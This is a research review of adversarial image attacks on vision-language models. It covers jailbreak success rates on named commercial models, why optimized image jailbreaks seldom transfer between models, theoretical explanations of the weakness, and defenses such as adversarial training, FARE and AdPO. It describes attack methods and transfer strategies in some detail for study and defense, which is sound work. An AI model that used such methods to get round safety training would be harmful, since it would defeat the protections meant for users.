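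Most of the commercial models resisted. The written request succeeded 2.5% of the time on GPT-4.1, 5% on GPT-4o and 10% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 35% on Gemini 2.0 Pro and 55% on Grok-2 Vision. The difference may come from safety training that includes pictures of text or from separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs, but these rates don't show which. The spread between companies suggests that a developer who works on this weakness can greatly reduce it.

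### Image jailbreaks seldom transfer

Text attacks soon caught up with image attacks, as Carlini and colleagues had expected. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used open language models to compute strings of text that also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried to find images that would transfer between models in the same way, but largely failed.

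The researchers used more than 40 open models, mostly from the Prismatic research collection, which combines different vision encoders, language models and training data. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were. When the researchers attacked 30 of the models one at a time, every attack succeeded within 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. Building a vision-language model can accidentally undo some of that training. But none of the images worked on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model.

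Optimizing an image on several classifiers at once often makes it more likely to fool other classifiers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

They then tested transfer where it should have been easiest, among four models with the same encoder, language model and initial connector, and overlapping training data. An image optimized on one model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model. Further training weakened the effect. An image optimized on a model after one pass through its training data raised that model's score after three passes to only about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack.

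One small difference in training prevented images from transferring between models. Some developers train the connector alone before training it together with the language model, while others skip that first stage. An image made for a model trained without this stage had no effect on its counterpart trained with it, although both started from identical parts. An attacker with access to eight models closely similar to the target could achieve nearly full transfer, except when the target was the model trained with the extra stage.

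Schaeffer and colleagues lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods, and they don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. Rando and colleagues also found no transfer in 2024, in tests that included Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start.

Qi and colleagues had reported some transfer the year before, but the effect that transferred was toxic language. An image made for MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic continuations from 34.2% to 57.5% in InstructBLIP and from 9.2% to 17.9% in LLaVA. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP are both built on Vicuna, and the researchers reported the best result from several images for each pair of models. Continuing a provocative text in a toxic way is also a less demanding test than carrying out a request that the model would have refused.

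### Two later claims of transfer

Yang and colleagues attack models with an image, a typed prompt that hides the harmful request inside a larger task, and a string of text that misleads content filters. They report a 52.8% success rate on nine commercial models, which seems to contradict these findings, but they tested the three parts separately only on six open models. The table shows how often people judged the attack successful.

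| Model | No attack | Image alone | Typed prompt alone | All parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.5% | 90.0% | 72.5% | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 17.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 25.0% | 85.0% | 57.5% | 85.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 15.0% | 67.5% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| NVLM-D 72B | 5.0% | 47.5% | 62.5% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 10.0% | 17.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% |

The researchers made the image on MiniGPT-4's encoder, so the other five rows measure transfer. Across those five, the image raised the average from 14.5% to 53.5%, which is evidence that some image jailbreaks transfer between older open models. On Llama 3.2 Vision, only three more of the 40 requests succeeded with the image. Yang and colleagues also report 44.3% for nine models, including commercial ones, but that figure is for the full attack. The typed prompt and the string could account for all of the success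 on commercial models, so the 52.8% doesn't measure the image's effect alone.

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, tested images while leaving the typed request unchanged. They made the images on LLaVA-1.5 with a budget of 32/255, twice that of most misdescription attacks. The main test used 100 images and counted a request as a success if any of them worked, and they also tested a single image. The table gives the results for one set of 100 harmful requests.

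| Model | Up to 100 images | One image |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 92% | 55% |
| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral | 69% | 26% |
| Idefics3 | 64% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 2% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2% | 0% |

The high rates in the first three rows are hard to reconcile with Schaeffer and colleagues' results. Allowing a hundred attempts explains part of the difference, but a single image also succeeded fairly often. The comparison lacks a success rate for unaltered images, and some of these models may comply with many of the requests anyway, as MiniGPT-4 did. Schaeffer and colleagues compared each optimized image with the image they started from, so their test is more informative.

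On two other sets of requests, the rates with up to 100 images reached 3% for GPT-5, 5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The highest figures come from a set whose starting pictures already illustrated the harmful request. The answers Lin and colleagues present as successes are also mild. GPT-5 gave safety advice about cannabis products, and Claude Sonnet 4 described licensed control of pest birds. Either model might have given the same answer with an ordinary picture. For these two models, the effect of the image is hard to distinguish from zero.

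Despite these low rates, the commercial models might still drop their safety training when shown an image made with their own weights, as every model in the white-box tests did. The tests also didn't include any models newer than 2025.

### Why wrong descriptions transfer better

O-Attack and VISTA showed that pixel changes computed on a few public encoders make most current commercial models misdescribe images. Optimized jailbreaks use the same kind of pixel changes, often larger ones, but mostly fail on models they weren't computed on.

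Safety training and filters explain part of the contrast. Safety training doesn't block an attack that makes a model describe geese, because describing geese is harmless. A jailbreak has to overcome the model's refusals and, in a commercial product, the filters as well. But these defenses don't explain what Schaeffer and colleagues found, because their open models had no filters and images made for those models jailbroke them easily.

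Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image has so many adjustable values that the search can always find a solution that works only on the models under attack, even when there are eight of them. Their images had 786,432 adjustable color values, while the text attack by Zou and colleagues adjusted only 20 tokens, which allows at most about 10¹⁰⁴ combinations. This would explain why attacking eight models was as quick as attacking one. But misdescription attacks also adjust hundreds of thousands of values and still transfer to other models, so what the attacker optimizes for must matter too.

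Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its internal representations transfer only if the models arrange those representations alike. They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a network computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x, a vector with H entries, and w is a list of weights. A second network uses a rotated representation, Q⁻¹φ(x), and weights Qᵀw that undo the rotation. The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to x affects both equally. Now suppose an attacker adds a vector δ directly to the representation. The outputs change by

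w · δ in the first network and w · (Qδ) in the second.

If δ is the most damaging vector of its length for the first network and Q is a random rotation, the second change divided by the first is the cosine of a random angle, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√H. For H = 4,096, a common size in language models, the second network typically shifts about 1.6% as much as the first, and half the time in the opposite direction.

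Real networks differ by more than a rotation, but experiments gave similar results. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Pixel changes made to fool one classifier fooled the others almost as often, while changes to internal layers rarely transferred. In language models, they optimized 80 vectors and placed them before the user's text. These vectors jailbroke the model they were made for but had almost no effect on independently developed models. They worked, however, across 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that differed only in later training. The representations of any two of those versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

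Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that only text is ordinary input for the language model inside a vision-language model, and that a picture acts more like a disturbance of its internal state. They gave the same pictures to different Prismatic models and found that no two connectors produced similar outputs. When they skipped the encoder and connector and optimized the vectors that enter the language model, the resulting attacks transferred between models. Text attacks computed on two of the models also worked on others, though success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. They conclude that the connector stops image jailbreaks from transferring.

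This account can't be right for images in general, because misdescription attacks also pass through the connector. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues did not test those attacks. The two results are still compatible, because developers train every connector on pictures and captions. Two connectors may produce very different vectors, but in both models a picture of geese has to lead to the word "geese". A misdescription attack moves a picture toward the encoder's representation of a real scene, and each connector then translates that scene correctly for its own language model.

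No ordinary picture means "stop refusing", so training doesn't lead different models to respond to the same image by dropping their refusals. An attacker who optimizes an image through one complete model can exploit quirks specific to its connector and language model. The result with the extra training stage supports this explanation, since changing how the connector was trained was enough to prevent transfer.

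Lin and colleagues' measurements of the optimized images support the same conclusion. They mixed the internal features of a jailbreak image with those of an ordinary picture. In a late layer, the attack survived a mixture with 40% ordinary features, but in an earlier layer it failed unless more than 90% of its own features remained. As the optimization went on, the images also relied more and more on very fine patterns with little recognizable content. A tiny change to the model's weights was enough to make an image fail. FORCE counteracts the dependence on both exact early-layer features and fine patterns, but it raised success rates on the similar open models by only about 12% in relative terms, so they seem to explain only a small part of the problem.

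Yang and colleagues' image is harder to explain. They optimized it through MiniGPT-4's connector to match the vectors of a piece of text, yet it also worked on four of the five other models. Perhaps an image that carries the meaning of a text is closer to a misdescription attack than to a typical jailbreak. Any sufficiently strange image may also weaken these older models' refusals, which a test with random noise could have shown.

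The exception for near-identical models may matter most in practice, because many companies build products by further training an open model that attackers can also download. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that an image made using the original model would keep part of its effect on a version given a little extra training and lose most of it on a version given a lot. Image jailbreaks could begin to transfer more widely if the representations of independent models become more alike as models grow, which Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues consider possible.

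## Why the weakness survives changes of architecture

Small pixel changes misled AlexNet in 2013, and they still mislead vision-language models that have a different architecture and learned from far more data, so the cause must be something these systems share. Researchers have looked for it in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, in the training data and in the way networks store information. These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different expectations about larger models.

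### Errors in high-dimensional space

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, in which many tiny changes add up, depends on how the classifier computes its answer. A more general argument, which does not depend on this, is that in a space with many dimensions, even a tiny set of errors can lie close to almost every point.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this with an artificial task. The classifier had to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 in 500-dimensional space from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same center. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search that stayed on the spheres still found misclassified points, on average only 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000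 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The researchers then proved a limit that holds for every classifier on this task. If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, where p is at least one half, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Errors are farthest from everything else when they form one round cap on the sphere. In high dimensions even a small cap reaches almost to the equator, and most of the sphere's surface lies near the equator. With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, the limit is about 0.10. An error rate of one in a million raises it only to about 0.21, so making errors 10,000 times rarer merely doubles the distance.

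The limit disappears only if the classifier makes no errors at all. A simpler network that suited the task achieved this with 50 million training examples. With one million, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but well over half of its 500 coefficients were wrong and it had adversarial examples.

Real images don't lie on spheres. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They assume that the classifier gives a label to every possible image and that the probability density of each class has an upper bound U. Take any class whose label covers at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either already misclassified or within a Euclidean distance ε of a misclassified image, with a probability of at least

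1 − U exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is 1 if the images of a class are spread evenly over the whole space, and it grows as they become more concentrated. Nobody knows its value for photographs, but a rough calculation suggests that it is enormous. Suppose that correlations between neighboring pixels restricted each color value in a 224 by 224 pixel image to half of its range. U would then be about 10 to the power of 45,313, and the theorem would guarantee an error only at a Euclidean distance of about 129. That is the distance produced by changing every value by about 85/255, whereas a change of 8/255 produces a distance of about 12. Photographs are probably more concentrated than this calculation assumes, which would make U even larger.

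The theorem therefore doesn't show that models must remain vulnerable to the small changes that fool them today. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats the sphere results as a warning about geometry rather than a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

Shafahi and colleagues also found that a higher pixel count is not in itself the problem. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion. Ordinary classifiers became easier to fool at higher resolution, but adversarially trained ones behaved as the theorem predicts. Enlarged digits with 3,136 values were also much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the greater complexity of photographs. They note that a classifier that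 can answer "I don't know" escapes the theorem, although an attacker could then make it give that answer for ordinary images.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights, of any fixed depth and any width, also have adversarial examples. The weakness can therefore exist before training.

Geometry is only part of the explanation. Alone, it would mean that a larger model gains robustness only by making fewer ordinary errors, and gains it slowly. Geometry implies that some error lies near a given image, but it doesn't explain why the same altered picture fools models that different companies trained, or why an attacker can choose the model's answer.

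### Predictive patterns that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered an explanation that covers both. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image x, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if

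average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

where δ is any pixel change within the attacker's budget. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It could be a faint texture that really is more common in pictures of cats but that an attacker can easily add or remove. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both types.

To show that such features exist, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabeled to a person. For each picture, they picked a new class, computed a small pixel change that made a standard classifier predict that class, and saved the altered picture under the new label. For example, a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

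| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same new class for all pictures of an original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing because, if every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns what dogs visibly look like will call ordinary dogs cats. To classify ordinary pictures correctly, it must have learned from the pixel changes, and whatever it learned must also be present in ordinary photographs. The second row is slightly less convincing because the pixel changes can also shift robust features a little. Gabriel Goh showed that this effect accounts for a small amount of the accuracy.

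In the reverse experiment, the researchers built pictures that mostly contained the features an adversarially trained classifier used. A new classifier trained on these pictures in the ordinary way did well on both normal and attacked test pictures, which suggests that the vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

If non-robust features predict the label, separately trained models are likely to learn the same ones, and an image that manipulates them will fool all of those models. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial images most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from these pictures. This pattern fits the explanation, though five architectures is a small sample.

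Not every adversarial image works this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't transfer between models, and a new classifier can't learn anything useful from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes. Image jailbreaks seldom transfer either, so most of them may resemble Nakkiran's images.

This account gives little reason to expect scale to help. More data of the same kind would confirm that the patterns are predictive, and a better learner might find more of them. The experiment covered only classifiers, but the argument should also apply to CLIP, because its training rewards anything in a picture that helps predict the caption. However, the account does not fully fit recent attacks. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people, but O-Attack's pixel changes, when amplified, showed outlines of the target objects.

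### Features that share the same dimensions

A third explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent many more features if it lets their directions overlap. This arrangement, known as superposition, works because only a few features are active in any one picture. If h is the layer's output, vᵢ the direction of feature i (with length 1) and aᵢ its strength, then reading off feature j gives

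vⱼ · h = aⱼ + sum over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The sum is interference from other features. It is usually small, but an attacker can activate many features slightly, each in the direction that raises the target reading. Suppose 500 features each overlap with "elephant" by 0.05. Activating each of them at a strength of 0.05 adds 1.25 to the "elephant" reading, more than the 1 added by an actual elephant that activates the feature at a strength of 1.

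Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When features were active less often, the networks represented more of them and became more vulnerable. Adversarial training had the reverse effect and led the networks to represent fewer features. Vulnerability also depended on how the features were arranged, and it dipped when they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

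Gorton and Lewis think superposition, in which features overlap in a layer's activity, may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Their evidence from a real network, ResNet-18, is thin and indirect because they had no way to change superposition directly in it. Instead, they used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to split a layer's activity into separate features and should do this less well when more features overlap. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained versions more accurately than that of standard versions, which suggests that the adversarially trained versions had less superposition.

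#### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made more specific predictions. They used an artificial task in which a linear network squeezes evidence for k classes through a layer with m dimensions. If E is the matrix that maps the input to this layer, and wₛ and wₜ are the directions of the original and target classes, the most effective change of a given length is proportional to

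Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

The changes found by projected gradient descent closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. A wider layer also gives the network more capacity, so the researchers ran another test in which they fixed the width and increased the number of classes, and robustness fell steadily.

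Attacks transferred between networks more often when the inputs were correlated. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 33% when inputs were correlated in pairs, and to 98% when a single cyclic pattern linked all the inputs and the networks learned nearly identical arrangements.

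The researchers then trained vision transformers on photographs. For each successful attack, they measured how the scores of all classes except the original and the target changed, and compared this with the changes predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The two-dimensional model is a rather extreme case, since it classified just 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. In models without a narrow layer, strong weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) also raised the correlation, from 0.14 to 0.79.

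These results show that interference shapes attacks, but not that it is the main reason they succeed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports in its review of the study that the transformers' robustness to attacks stayed low and roughly constant as the layer was narrowed. If interference were the main cause, the models with wider layers should have been harder to fool. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but do not claim that it is necessary. They also conclude that an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input.

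#### Whether robust networks store fewer features

The superposition account also implies that adversarial training should make networks represent fewer features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it sometimes does the opposite. They estimated the effective number of features from how evenly a layer's activity was spread over the units of a sparse autoencoder. Adversarial training as much as doubled this number on tasks with two classes, but cut it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the deep layers rose up to fourfold. Robustness therefore doesn't seem to require fewer features, at least in networks with capacity to spare. These results, like Gorton and Lewis's, depend on how well the autoencoder recovers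 the features, and the two studies use different measures.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. The study used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, but with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones representing non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop the 70 weak features and no others at all four levels of sparsity, including two at which ordinary training dropped none.

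The setup almost guarantees this result. The strong features were 30 times as strong as the weak ones, and the attacker's budget was a tenth of the average length of the input. By a rough calculation, that budget was more than four times the highest value a weak feature could take. The attacker could erase or fake any weak feature completely, so keeping the weak features was of little use to the network.

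A wider layer should help if the weakness comes from overlap between features (superposition), provided the number of features stays the same, but it won't help if the weakness comes from patterns in the data (non-robust features). In practice, larger models probably also learn more features. The language model Llama 3 8B, for example, chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using a vector with 4,096 dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that it is still unclear how common the mechanism is in deep networks and whether it is necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

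### Why different models represent pictures alike

Attacks transfer between models partly because developers reuse components. Jain and colleagues point out that a reused vision encoder carries weaknesses from its earlier training into the new model. If that encoder is public, an attack on it is almost a direct attack on part of the target.

Reuse can't explain everything, since O-Attack also works on Qwen3.5, which does not just reuse CLIP. Similar training data probably accounts for much of the rest. Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts that models trained on similar pictures will rely on the same patterns, and Stevinson and colleagues' predicts that they will arrange those patterns in similar ways. The vision transformers support the second prediction. The overlaps between their classes correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across different random starting weights, and related classes such as cats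 and dogs ended up close together. These transformers all had the same architecture, so the test is weaker evidence about models from different companies.

Nie and colleagues used centered kernel alignment to argue that separate models represent scenes alike, but this measure needs careful interpretation because it depends on how features are arranged as well as on which features are present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 analysis by Liu and colleagues showing that two networks with exactly the same features can score as less similar than two that share only some of them. Sensitivity to arrangement may be an advantage for predicting transfer, because the transfer rate followed the arrangement in Stevinson and colleagues' experiments.

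If attacks transfer mainly because models share training data, a new architecture trained on the same web images would remain vulnerable to attacks computed on older encoders. A model trained on very different images might resist those attacks better, but an attacker with access to its weights could still compute new ones.

### Whether the same images fool people

If adversarial images exploit real patterns in photographs, people might be sensitive to some of them too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people with pictures of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbages. Each picture appeared for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing. The person then chose between two labels.

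The researchers computed the pixel changes on ten convolutional networks, after adding a layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 out of 255, enough to be visible. To control for picture quality, they also added the same changes upside down. In another condition, both answer choices were wrong. For example, a person might see an airplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". This tested whether the changes could steer a person's answer rather than just make the picture harder to see.

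Elsayed and colleagues found that the altered images influenced people's answers. But they had limited the changes so that someone with unlimited time would still recognize the original object. The brief display also limits the brain's use of feedback, which makes human vision more like a network that processes a picture in a single pass. The experiment therefore shows that people and machines share some sensitivity to these changes, but it doesn't show that people make the same mistakes in everyday conditions.

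Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that subtler changes also influence people's choices. The effect is much weaker than their example of a machine error, in which a network confidently labels an elephant "clock".

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a machine had labeled fooling images. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 of the CPPN patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved against AlexNet, and for each one chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from another pattern. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For this and five further tests, each with 200 people, the table shows the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance and the share of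 images on which agreement was above chance.

| Task | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between AlexNet's label and a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Choose between AlexNet's first and second choices | 91% | 71% |
| Guess AlexNet's label from a list of 48 | 88% | 79% |
| Name the pattern, using the same 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
| Match a label to one of eight static images | 81% | 100% |
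| Guess how a network misread an altered digit | 89% | 73% |

These percentages are easy to overinterpret. With 48 labels, guessing is right about 2% of the time, so a person could beat chance and still disagree with AlexNet about most of the images. In the digit test, people weren't allowed to give the digit's original identity, which was presumably what most of them saw. Choosing the best of several labels also differs from recognizing an object, since someone may pick "bagel" for a golden blob without believing that it shows a bagel.

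*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, a 2020 reply, found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly from person to person and image to image. Much of it seemed to come from people making educated guesses based on features such as color. Agreement dropped to nearly chance after controlling for factors such as the choice of images and the available labels. It was also low for images that several networks had confidently given the same label.

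Human and machine vision overlap somewhat, but the experiments don't measure the gap fairly. Nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so every image in the human studies was in effect a transfer attack from machines to people. People might be more vulnerable if an attacker could optimize images against them directly. But they have an advantage when they can keep looking, because they can move their eyes and re-examine a suspicious detail.

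## Training and filtering against altered images

Developers can train a model on adversarial images, or leave the model unchanged and clean or check each image before the model answers. Defenses of both types have looked strong in their developers' own tests. Adversarial training has held up better against attackers who adapt to it, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training.

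### Training on the worst permitted change

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss even after an attacker has altered those pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

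where θ is the network's weights, x is a picture with the correct label y, J is the loss and δ is any pixel change within the perturbation budget. The maximization is the attack and the minimization is the training.

In practice, training alternates between attacking the network and updating its weights. For each batch of pictures, projected gradient descent starts from a random point within the budget and takes several steps that raise the loss. The training program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. Because each attack targets the current network, the network can't just memorize a fixed set of altered pictures.

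The attack used in training has to be strong. When attacks could change an image by a large amount, networks trained against the one-step attack learned to handle its images but gained no robustness to attacks with many steps. Mądry and colleagues also checked whether projected gradient descent was missing changes that would raise the loss much more. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses were all close together. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that other attacks using gradients would do little better.

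"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used seven attack steps for each CIFAR-10 picture, so each training update took roughly eight gradient computations instead of one. The adversarially trained network got 87.3% of ordinary pictures right, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design after normal training. Under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255, it still got 45.8% right. Larger networks did better, while very small ones sometimes gave the same answer for every picture. Later scaling studies examined the effect of network size more closely.

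Some of the accuracy loss probably occurs because adversarial training teaches the network to ignore the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe, even in unaltered images.

### Replacing the vision encoder

Training a complete vision-language model this way would be expensive. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained only the vision encoder, which LLaVA and many other models of the time had taken from CLIP. Their method, FARE, minimizes

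max over δ of ‖g(x + δ) − g₀(x)‖²

where g₀ is the original encoder and g is the new one. The new encoder learns to give an attacked picture nearly the same vector that the original gave the clean picture. Since δ can also be zero, clean pictures keep roughly their old vectors too. The new encoder can therefore go straight into LLaVA without any retraining of the connector or the language model. Training took two passes through ImageNet, without labels, and about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP.

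An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to pick the right ImageNet label for attacked pictures. This distorted the vectors of pictures outside the ImageNet classes. With both methods trained at 2/255, TeCoA lowered LLaVA-1.5's average score on four ordinary benchmarks from 76.2 to 61.6, while FARE lowered it to 71.1.

Schlarmann and colleagues then tried to make LLaVA output exact sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, using 10,000 attack steps per picture. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original encoder at a budget of 2/255, but none succeeded against a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, at a budget of either 2/255 or 4/255. Pictures optimized against LLaVA with its original encoder also failed against LLaVA with the FARE encoder.

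The robust encoder also helped against image jailbreaks with larger budgets than it was trained on. Under Qi and colleagues' attack at 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 harmful requests with the original encoder and 15 with the robust one. Without an attack, it complied with 12 with the original encoder and 13 with the robust one. At 64/255, the model with the robust encoder complied with 23. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that a better jailbreak attack might do more damage.

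Training at 4/255 reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures much more for some datasets than for others, so the average can understate the loss for a particular user. When the researchers used the encoders alone as classifiers, average accuracy on 13 datasets other than ImageNet fell from 73.1% to 61.1%, while accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.6% to 18.3%.

### AdPO

Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, reduced this cost with preference optimization, a technique that teaches language models to favor one answer over another. During training, a vision-language model describes a clean picture and an attacked version of it. The description of the clean picture becomes the preferred answer a, and the description of the attacked one becomes the rejected answer b. The first part of the loss is

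−log σ( β [ r(a | clean) − r(b | attacked) ] )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is a constant, and r is the log probability of an answer minus its log probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The loss falls when the model becomes more likely to give the good description for the clean picture, or less likely to give the bad one for the attacked picture.

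This doesn't train the model to describe an attacked picture correctly, so a second part of the loss rewards the good description when the model is given the attacked picture. Words to which the model already assigns a high probability get more weight.

To save computation, Liu and colleagues trained with a small language model of 450 million parameters, changed only the encoder's weights, and then moved the encoder to LLaVA-1.5 7B. The table shows LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 questions.

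| Encoder | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP (FARE), trained at 2/255 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| Robust CLIP (FARE), trained at 4/255 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |
| AdPO, trained at 2/255 | 73.6% | 52.3% | 37.6% |

AdPO lost less than one point on clean pictures and was the most robust. Its accuracy fell to 22.5% at 8/255 and 14.9% at 16/255, compared with 10.1% and 3.1% for FARE. It also worked on newer models with other encoders. Qwen2.5-VL scored 84.1% on clean pictures, almost the same as before, and 48.5% on attacked ones, while InternVL3.5 scored 82.5% and 47.2%. Liu and colleagues do not state the budget for those two tests.

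AdPO's lead over FARE may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Liu and colleagues probably copied their figures for the original encoder and FARE from Schlarmann and colleagues, since the numbers match to the decimal. Schlarmann and colleagues finished with a more precise attack and, for questions, added attacks aimed at particular wrong answers. Liu and colleagues mention neither step when describing their own attack.

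In their test, none of 100 attempts to force an exact sentence succeeded against AdPO at 4/255. But AdPO did fail when the attacker's sentence was close to the truth. One attack made the model describe a white frisbee as a white plate, and another made it describe people walking down a street as playing there. Someone relying on the answer could find a small, plausible error like this harder to notice than an absurd one.

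Both defenses predate O-Attack and VISTA, whose main tests used perturbation budgets four to eight times those used in the defenses' training. The transfer test on robust encoders is encouraging, but Schlarmann and colleagues made the test images on ordinary models with a budget of 4/255. The test doesn't show how the encoders would perform at 16/255, or against an attacker who used a robust encoder as a surrogate.

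### Weaknesses that the training leaves open

Adversarially trained encoders can do worse than ordinary ones on misleading images that contain no computed pixel changes. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, including three standard CLIP models and six trained with FARE or TeCoA. One test used ImageNet-A, 7,500 unaltered photographs that earlier networks consistently misclassified but people classify with about 90% accuracy. Another used 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words attached. The FARE and TeCoA models classified 34.17% of the ImageNet-A photographs and 31.6% of the photographs with misleading words correctly. Standard CLIP did better on both tests, although the two groups did about equally well on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

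The groups compared contain different numbers of models, so some of the gap may come from which models the researchers chose. The robust encoders' general loss of accuracy outside ImageNet could also explain part of the gap. Jia and colleagues mostly tested encoders with separate components added for each task, so the results may not carry over to complete vision-language models.

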